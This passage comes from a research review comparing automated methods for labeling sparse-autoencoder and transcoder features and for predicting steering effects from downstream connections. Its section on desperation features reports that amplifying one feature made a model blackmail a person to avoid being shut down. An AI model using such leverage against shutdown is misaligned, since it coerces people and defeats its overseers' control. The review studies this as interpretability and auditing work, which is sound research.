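| MaxAct* | 2.3 billion | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Neuronpedia | unknown | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

The comparison between CircuitLens and MaxAct* on 2.3 billion tokens is the most informative, because both use strong activations from the same texts. CircuitLens has higher clarity in all ten layers, and the gap ranges from 0.33 in layer 0 (0.82 versus 0.49) to 0.10 in layers 12 and 25. It has higher responsiveness in nine layers, and purity is nearly even. This comparison is the best evidence that connections help an explainer model, but CircuitLens also groups the texts and uses a different prompt, and either could account for some of the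 gain.

The results for responsiveness and purity are less certain than those for clarity, because the averages come from the appendix of *Circuit Insights* and a table in its main text gives much lower values for layers 0, 7 and 12. For example, Neuronpedia's responsiveness in layer 12 is 0.55 in the appendix and 0.10 in the main text. In layer 0, the method with the higher purity differs between the two tables. With 2.3 billion tokens, CircuitLens scores 0.71 and Neuronpedia 0.57 in the appendix, but in the main text CircuitLens scores 0.04 and Neuronpedia 0.09. CircuitLens scores higher on clarity in both tables.

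CircuitLens improves a lot with the larger sample, but it also switches to using only strong activations, and that switch may matter as much as the extra text. A sparse feature is inactive on most sentences, so most of the 450 sentences that FADE draws from outside the top will not activate it. The scores then depend mainly on the strongest activations, which favors labels written from strongly activating examples. Golimblevskaia and colleagues still think that sampling activations of every strength gives a more faithful picture of what a feature does.

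Adding WeightLens tokens raises all three scores on the small sample. It closes about 40% of the gap in clarity between the small and large samples, which is enough to beat MaxAct* in eight of the ten layers with about one hundredth of the text. It closes less than a quarter of the gap in responsiveness and purity, and both scores remain well below those of MaxAct*. Combining the two kinds of evidence therefore makes labels less dependent on the sample, but using a large sample improves the scores more than adding the tokens does.

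### Why faithfulness is low for every method

Faithfulness is between 0 and 0.07 for every method in every layer except the last, where the averages range from 0.03 to 0.15. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute the low scores to the transcoders. A residual-stream SAE decomposes everything in the stream at a given layer, while a transcoder feature accounts for only part of what one MLP adds. Other features and layers carry similar concepts, so changing a single feature rarely has a large effect.

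Earlier results from Puri and colleagues fit this explanation. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, faithfulness averaged about 0.17 for SAE features and 0.01 for MLP neurons, each of which also supplies only part of what an MLP adds. Label quality also seems to matter little here. WeightLens labels have almost exactly the same faithfulness with or without the promoted tokens, even though those tokens describe the feature's direct effect on the output.

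The steering score records only increases in a concept, so a feature that suppresses a concept can score near zero even with a perfect label. Puri and colleagues also ran the steering test only on features that scored at least 0.5 on both clarity and responsiveness. If an average counts the skipped features as zero, it partly reflects how many features failed those earlier tests. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest steering whole circuits instead of single features.

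### The features WeightLens can't label

WeightLens has validated labels for only about a third of Gemma's features. Neuronpedia's labels also score worse on the remaining features than on that third, especially in layer 21.

The baselines' own scores suggest that the WeightLens comparison covers only the easier group. In six of the ten layers, the same Neuronpedia labels have lower clarity in the CircuitLens results than in the WeightLens results. The difference is largest, in relative terms, in layer 12, where the score falls from 0.28 to 0.14. (In the other four layers, the scores are practically identical, so the CircuitLens averages may also lean toward easier features.)

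If a missing label counted as zero, WeightLens's average clarity would drop from 0.63 to about 0.21, roughly half the baselines' score in the CircuitLens comparison. This scoring penalizes WeightLens too heavily for producing no label when it has no evidence, but someone who needs a label for a particular feature has only about a one-in-three chance of getting one. WeightLens's lead on clarity therefore applies to features that fire on specific tokens, and is little evidence of how well it labels the abstract features in the middle layers.

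WeightLens also has an advantage on clarity, even among the features it can label, because it checks its labels against the feature and the baselines do not. Its validation step keeps only tokens that make the feature fire, and the clarity score then measures whether texts based on those tokens also make it fire. The two tests differ because the judge writes the tokens into longer texts, but a label that has passed the first is likely to do well on the second.

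### How good are the baselines and the judge?

Neuronpedia's labels are a weak baseline. Golimblevskaia and colleagues couldn't find detailed documentation of how Neuronpedia produced them. For SAE features in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, Puri and colleagues compared Neuronpedia's labels with those from a simple method that picks words common in a feature's activation examples and rare elsewhere. The simple method's labels scored almost the same on clarity (0.42 versus 0.43), higher on responsiveness (0.72 versus 0.67), and lower on purity (0.53 versus 0.60).

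MaxAct* is stronger, partly because its creators used FADE to improve its prompts, but it could still be better. On the same SAE features, clarity rose from 0.57 to 0.60 when the explainer model received 50 activation examples instead of 15, from 0.57 to 0.61 when the prompt had 20 worked examples of labeling instead of two, and from 0.58 to 0.61 when GPT-4o replaced GPT-4o mini as the explainer model. These changes could remove most of WeightLens's 0.13 lead over MaxAct* if their benefits added up and carried over to transcoders.

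The judge also makes mistakes. Puri and colleagues compared ratings from GPT-4o mini, their usual judge, with those from the larger GPT-4o on nearly 288,000 sentences. The smaller model agreed on 93% of the sentences that GPT-4o rated as unrelated to the label and on 79% of the clear matches. Because unrelated sentences are so common, the 7% error rate amounts to about 16,000 sentences, about as many as the clear matches on which the models agree. FADE discards the errors that got the middle rating, but the rest count as false matches.

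A judge can also have systematic biases. Puri and colleagues suspect that a model might describe a feature for a concept in English as a feature for the concept itself, but mention the language if the feature were for the same concept in German. If the explainer model has the same bias, the judge may not detect the error.

Small differences between methods may be noise. If scores vary across features with a standard deviation of 0.3, an average over 250 features has a standard error of about 0.02. The scoring is also partly random, since the judge writes new texts and rates new samples each time. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin checked different scores, which measure the quality of whole SAEs, and found that rerunning them on the same SAE with a new random seed changed the results more than researchers had assumed.

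Even an accurate score measures only how well a label fits a feature, not whether the feature is a meaningful part of the model's computation. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), random baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

### Labels from activation examples have improved too

An explainer model can also test its labels without connections. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-5 a feature's ten strongest activation examples and has it propose four hypotheses. For each hypothesis, GPT-5 writes a text that should activate the feature, and a program measures whether it does. GPT-5 then accepts, rejects or revises the hypothesis, or tries another text. It combines the surviving hypotheses into the final label, which can have several parts if the feature responds to several things.

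For one transcoder feature in Qwen3-4B, the ordinary label was "English negative contractions using 'n't'". SAGE found that neither "won't" nor "don't" activated the feature, and narrowed the label to the ending of "can't". For another feature, about locks in multithreaded code, it found that a sentence about locking a door did not activate it.

Han and colleagues tested 120 features from three models and compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method, also using GPT-5. One of their scores, which resembles clarity, is the share of sentences written from the label that activate the feature at more than half the strength of its strongest example. SAGE raised this share from 0.30 to 0.59 on average. The other score, the correlation between predicted and actual activations, rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. For the Qwen features, the only transcoder features in the test, the first score rose from 0.17 to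 0.40 and the second barely, from 0.66 to 0.68.

Like WeightLens, SAGE does best on a score that closely resembles its own check. Testing a label on the feature should make the label better at activating it, with or without connections. So part of WeightLens's advantage in clarity may come from its validation step and not from the weights. However, ten features per layer is a small sample, and Han and colleagues didn't compare SAGE with WeightLens or CircuitLens.

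Harder tests can also reveal labels that are too broad. The clarity score in FADE compares texts written to fit a label with random sentences, and *Semantic Regexes* (2025) scores labels in a structured language the same way. But random sentences make the test easy. If a feature fires only on semicolons in academic citations, few random sentences will activate it, so the comparison won't show that the label "semicolons" is too broad.

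Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, look instead for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. In this example, those would be sentences with semicolons outside citations. They report that such sentences expose biases in existing labeling methods. They also improve the quality of labels by splitting each one into components and revising it step by step. This kind of test could be especially hard for token lists, because a list can't express the context in which a token matters.

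In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) later applied a similar test to features that supposedly represent reasoning. They inserted tokens into texts to see whether superficial cues alone could activate these features, and had a language model search for counterexamples to the features' labels. They found no genuine reasoning features.

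*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) inserts a feature's decoder vector into a language model and trains the model's later layers to describe it in words. The trained model writes a label from that vector alone, without activation examples or labeled neighbors, and it can also describe features it didn't see in training. If its labels prove accurate, connection-based methods will have to compete with it.

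### What would a fair comparison look like?

None of the scores for WeightLens and CircuitLens measure what happens when an explainer model reads the labels of a feature's neighbors. A direct test would give one explainer model four versions of the evidence for each feature:

- activation examples alone
- the labels, signs and strengths of its connections alone
- both together
- activation examples plus the connections of an unrelated feature

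The fourth version is a control, because a longer prompt with more labels might change the answer even if the labels were unrelated to the feature.

Researchers would draw the features at random from every layer and report how many got no usable label. All versions would use the same texts. The neighbors' labels would also have to come from those texts, because labels based on a larger sample would bring in extra evidence. The explainer model would get the same word limit and the same number of chances to test and revise each label. A judge from a different model family would then score the labels on new texts, including close negatives like those Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi use.

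If the third version predicted better than both the first and the fourth, the neighbors' labels would be adding useful information. Repeating the test with 24 million and 2.3 billion tokens would show whether those labels still help when there are plenty of activation examples.

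## Do labeled downstream features predict better what a feature does?

Labeled downstream features probably do help predict what a feature does, but the direct evidence is one small experiment. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) found that a language model was somewhat better at guessing which feature would change an answer when it was shown what each candidate connects to. Larger studies comparing activation examples with output tokens help explain why downstream features might add useful information.

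### Two tests for every label

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, had GPT-4o mini label features from three kinds of evidence:

- **Activation examples:** the five sentences on which the feature fires most strongly. (Most of these labels came ready-made from Neuronpedia.)
- **Promoted tokens:** the top and bottom 50 tokens in the feature's vocabulary projection.
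- **Measured output changes:** the tokens whose logits change most when the researchers amplify the feature on 32 random passages. Unlike the projection, this includes effects that pass through later layers.

For the input test, another model writes five sentences that fit the label and five unrelated ones. The label passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the sentences that fit. It fails if the feature is inactive on all ten, so a random label would usually pass less than half the time.

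For the output test, the researchers hold the feature at a fixed value while the model continues a short opening such as "I think". They use three openings and four values, two of them negative, for a total of 12 continuations. They do the same with two random features, then ask a judge model which of the three sets of continuations matches the first feature's label. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

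The samples had 4,160 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, 2,560 from Llama 3.1 8B, and 2,560 neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each cell gives the percentage of labels that passed the input test, then the output test:

| Evidence | Gemma, residual-stream SAEs | Gemma, MLP SAEs | Llama, residual-stream SAE | Llama Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation examples | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
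| Promoted tokens | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| Measured output changes | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| All three, pooled into one label | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| All three labels, joined end to end | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

The margins of error are between one and three points. Activation examples do better than either kind of output evidence on the input test in every column. Output evidence usually does better on the output test. But for Llama's SAE features, labels from activation examples do as well on that test as labels from measured output changes, and better than labels from promoted tokens. For residual-stream features in GPT-2 small, all three score nearly the same.

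Labels for MLP features pass the output test less often than labels for residual-stream features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that each MLP changes the residual stream only gradually, so its features are harder to steer. Golimblevskaia and colleagues give a similar reason for their own low faithfulness scores.

### Why combined labels did best

For all three groups of SAE features, a combined label had the highest score on each test. The simplest explanation is that a label with both kinds of information contains information useful for each test. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a shorter account of the same work, gives the example of a feature in layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B that fires on words like "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", and promotes "week", "day" and "year". Neither list explains the feature on its own, but together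 they suggest that it helps complete phrases like "election year".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23%, the label based on promoted tokens was broader than the one based on examples. The labels had no clear relation for the remaining 13%. A combined label therefore adds information for many features, at least among those that either method can label well.

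Part of the gain on the input test may come from a change of prompt rather than from the extra evidence. Pooling raised that score by ten points for Gemma's residual-stream features, whereas adding promoted tokens to WeightLens labels made them worse at activating the feature. The pooled labels came from a new prompt, while most of the labels from activation examples came from Neuronpedia's older one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reproduced the quality of Neuronpedia's labels using Neuronpedia's procedure, but that doesn't separate the effect of the new prompt from that of the extra evidence.

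Output evidence also takes less computation to use. Labeling all the MLP features in Gemma 2 2B from activation examples takes roughly 140 times as much computation as labeling them from the tokens they promote, even with a small text sample.

Output evidence can also help find inputs that activate features with no activation examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features in Gemma 2 2B and tried about 1,600 prompts on each, made from the output evidence. The prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9.1% of the MLP features. Only 12% of the successes involved a sentence written from a label, and most came from a single token placed at the start of a text. With so many attempts per feature, some prompts may have worked by luck.

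Researchers who test labels only on inputs would miss much of the benefit of output evidence. Parkhamchuk and Payne examined 50 SAE features in Gemma 2 2B by hand and judged seven easier to explain by their effect on the output. One of these predicts that the next word will relate to applications. A human-written label describing this prediction scored 55% on a test of which sentences activate the feature, while an automated label describing the input scored 85.5%. Their labeling agent could steer features but rarely did, because steering didn't improve its score.

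### Which features are worth steering?

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, used output effects to choose features rather than to label them. They gave each feature two scores, both based on the top 20 tokens in its vocabulary projection. The input score is the share of the tokens that most activate the feature that are also in this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the listed token that the model now ranks highest. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, the output score is the increase in

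(1 − r/V) × p

caused by the amplification. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and features in the last third tended to have the reverse. Few features scored high on both.

One feature in layer 8 fires on "primary", and its top projected tokens are all forms of that word. Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. On the opening "She saw a", moderate steering with this feature doesn't make the model write "primary", and strong steering makes it repeat "school", as if the last word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22, whose projected tokens are forms of "hair", has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When Arad and colleagues steered with it, the model wrote about "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess".

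The "primary" feature shows why someone might look at downstream features. The projection gives the word that the feature detects, but the feature affects what the model predicts after that word. Later features presumably turn "primary" into a prediction of "school", and a list of them might have revealed this effect.

Arad and colleagues also tested their selection method on AxBench, a benchmark for steering. After they dropped features with output scores below 0.1, SAE steering scored 0.546 and 0.470 in two layers of Gemma 2 9B. They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement over the 0.191 and 0.140 reported in the AxBench paper. But their run without the filter scored 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter accounts for gains of about 86% and 21%. The filtered average also leaves out every concept whose feature failed the filter. Asking the model for the concept in the prompt scored about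 1.07 in both layers.

The output score shows whether a feature promotes its listed tokens on a neutral prompt, but not whether the feature matters for the answer to a particular question.

### Two features for "green"

Goel and colleagues at Anthropic studied pairs of features with similar activation examples and promoted tokens. The first pair are cross-layer transcoder features that fire on the same token in the prompt "What is the color of grass?" Both are in the middle layers, have activation examples from code about the color green, and promote almost only forms of "green". The researchers then ranked each feature's downstream neighbors by TWERA, which rescales the virtual weight between a feature and its neighbor by how they fire together.

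| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Main downstream features | the next digits of a hex color code; code that sets a color by its hex value | color names in several languages and in code; saying the word "green" |
| Effect of inhibiting it on "What is the color of grass?" | answer stays "Green" | "Green" becomes "Red" |
| Effect of inhibiting it on "What is the hex value of green?" | 00FF00 becomes 0000FF | not reported |

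(A hex code gives the amounts of red, green and blue in a color, two digits for each, so 00FF00 is pure green and 0000FF pure blue.)

The hex prompt is the most convincing part of the example. On the grass prompt, the researchers were explaining a difference they had already observed. Feature A's connections then suggested a new prompt on which this feature, which had seemed to do nothing, should matter, and it did. The activation examples might also have suggested a prompt about code, but equally for both features. It would help to know what inhibiting feature B does on the hex prompt. If that changed the answer too, B would be a general feature for green, and the two features would be less distinct than the table suggests.

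A second example uses the prompt "What is the color of a sapphire?" and three features that all look related to blue. Their downstream connections suggest that the first is about naming the color blue, the second about red, green and blue as a set of channels, and the third about colors in general. Inhibiting the first changes the answer from "blue" to "red", but inhibiting either of the others does not.

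### Ranking features that look alike

To test this more systematically, Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when they inhibited it. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates from most to least likely to be that feature, and varied the evidence it received. With n candidates, the score is

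normalized rank = (rank of the correct feature − 1) / (n − 1)

so 0 means that Opus always put the correct feature first, and 1 that it always put it last.

Random ranking would score 0.5 on average for any group size n, because the correct feature's average rank would be (n + 1)/2 and the score is (rank − 1)/(n − 1). The researchers put the correct feature in every position of the prompt equally often, so Opus would also have scored 0.5 if it had repeated the order in which it saw the candidates.

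The last column converts each score into an average place among four candidates:

| Evidence | Normalized rank | Average place out of four |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.500 | 2.50 |
| Activation examples | 0.457 | 2.37 |
| Examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 | 2.34 |
| Examples and downstream features | 0.381 | 2.14 |
| Examples, promoted tokens and downstream features | 0.355 | 2.07 |

With the standard evidence, Opus did little better than chance. Adding downstream features to that evidence moved the correct feature up about a quarter of a place in Opus's ranking. Even with all the evidence, Opus covered only 29% of the distance from random to perfect ranking. Goel and colleagues call the improvement modest and say the problem is far from solved, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like preliminary ones that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

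They report no measure of uncertainty, and ten groups is very few. If the correct feature in just one group went from always last to always first, the average over ten groups would fall by 0.1. Downstream features improved on examples and promoted tokens by less than that, 0.091, so one or two groups could account for the whole gain. Asking Opus several times about each group reduces the noise in its answers, but it doesn't make the groups more representative.

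Goel and colleagues also deliberately grouped features that were hard to tell apart using the standard evidence, so that evidence was bound to do badly. Examples and promoted tokens would probably do better on randomly chosen features, leaving less for downstream features to add. The task was easier than real use because exactly one candidate in each group had an effect, whereas someone auditing a model doesn't know whether any of the candidates matters.

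Two comparisons would make the result easier to interpret. One would give Opus the downstream neighbors of an unrelated feature, to check that the content of the list matters. The other would give it measured output changes of the kind Gur-Arieh and colleagues used. These include a feature's effects through every path in the later layers, while a TWERA list covers only its direct connections to downstream features. But averaging output changes over random passages might hide the effect of a feature that matters only for questions about hex codes, an effect that a downstream label can describe.

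### Describing desperation or acting on it

Goel and colleagues also applied the method to a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognizes the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. The researchers looked for a feature that could change this and found several related to desperation, which had similar examples and promoted tokens.

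Only one of the candidate features had downstream connections that suggested experiencing desperation and acting on it. The others connected to features for discussing desperation. When the researchers amplified that one feature, the model resorted to blackmail, but amplifying any of the others had no effect. This is one case with a handful of candidates, but an auditor may have many similar features to check, and a better guess about what each one does would save work.

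### Other ways to predict the effect

The Transformer Circuits Thread lists no follow-up through early July 2026. Researchers elsewhere have since tried to predict steering effects from a feature's weights and activation statistics, without using labels.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered 300 SAE features in each of four models and measured both whether a feature changes the logits in the same direction across texts and how many later features it disturbs relative to its effect on the output. Statistics computed before steering predicted these better than the feature's firing frequency or activation strength alone. The best predictor differed by model. In GPT-2 small, it was how much other features' decoder vectors crowd the feature's own. In Pythia-70M, the feature's direct effect on the logits best predicted the disturbance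 to later features.

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, measured how strongly they had to steer a feature before a model refused 10 percentage points more requests. Features with many close neighbors among the decoder vectors needed less steering, perhaps because steering one also steers its neighbors. The rank correlation between neighbor density and the steering needed was −0.546 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B and −0.288 in a layer of Gemma 2 2B. How often features fire together added little to the prediction, though they measured this on only 99 prompts. Their method doesn't predict what steering a feature will do, because they had already selected features relevant to refusal.

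Context makes such predictions harder. Hoang and colleagues tested features that are almost always active when Gemma 2 2B does tasks like copying a word or applying a rule from the prompt. Removing the feature changed the logits in a consistent direction across prompts in only 3 of 239 cases. Yet on one task, removing nine of these features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other similarly active features left it at about 94%.

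A list of promoted tokens can't accurately describe a feature that helps copy "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another. A downstream label such as "repeats an earlier word" could be right on both prompts. But Hoang and colleagues measured only logits, so it is unclear whether these features drive the same later features across prompts.
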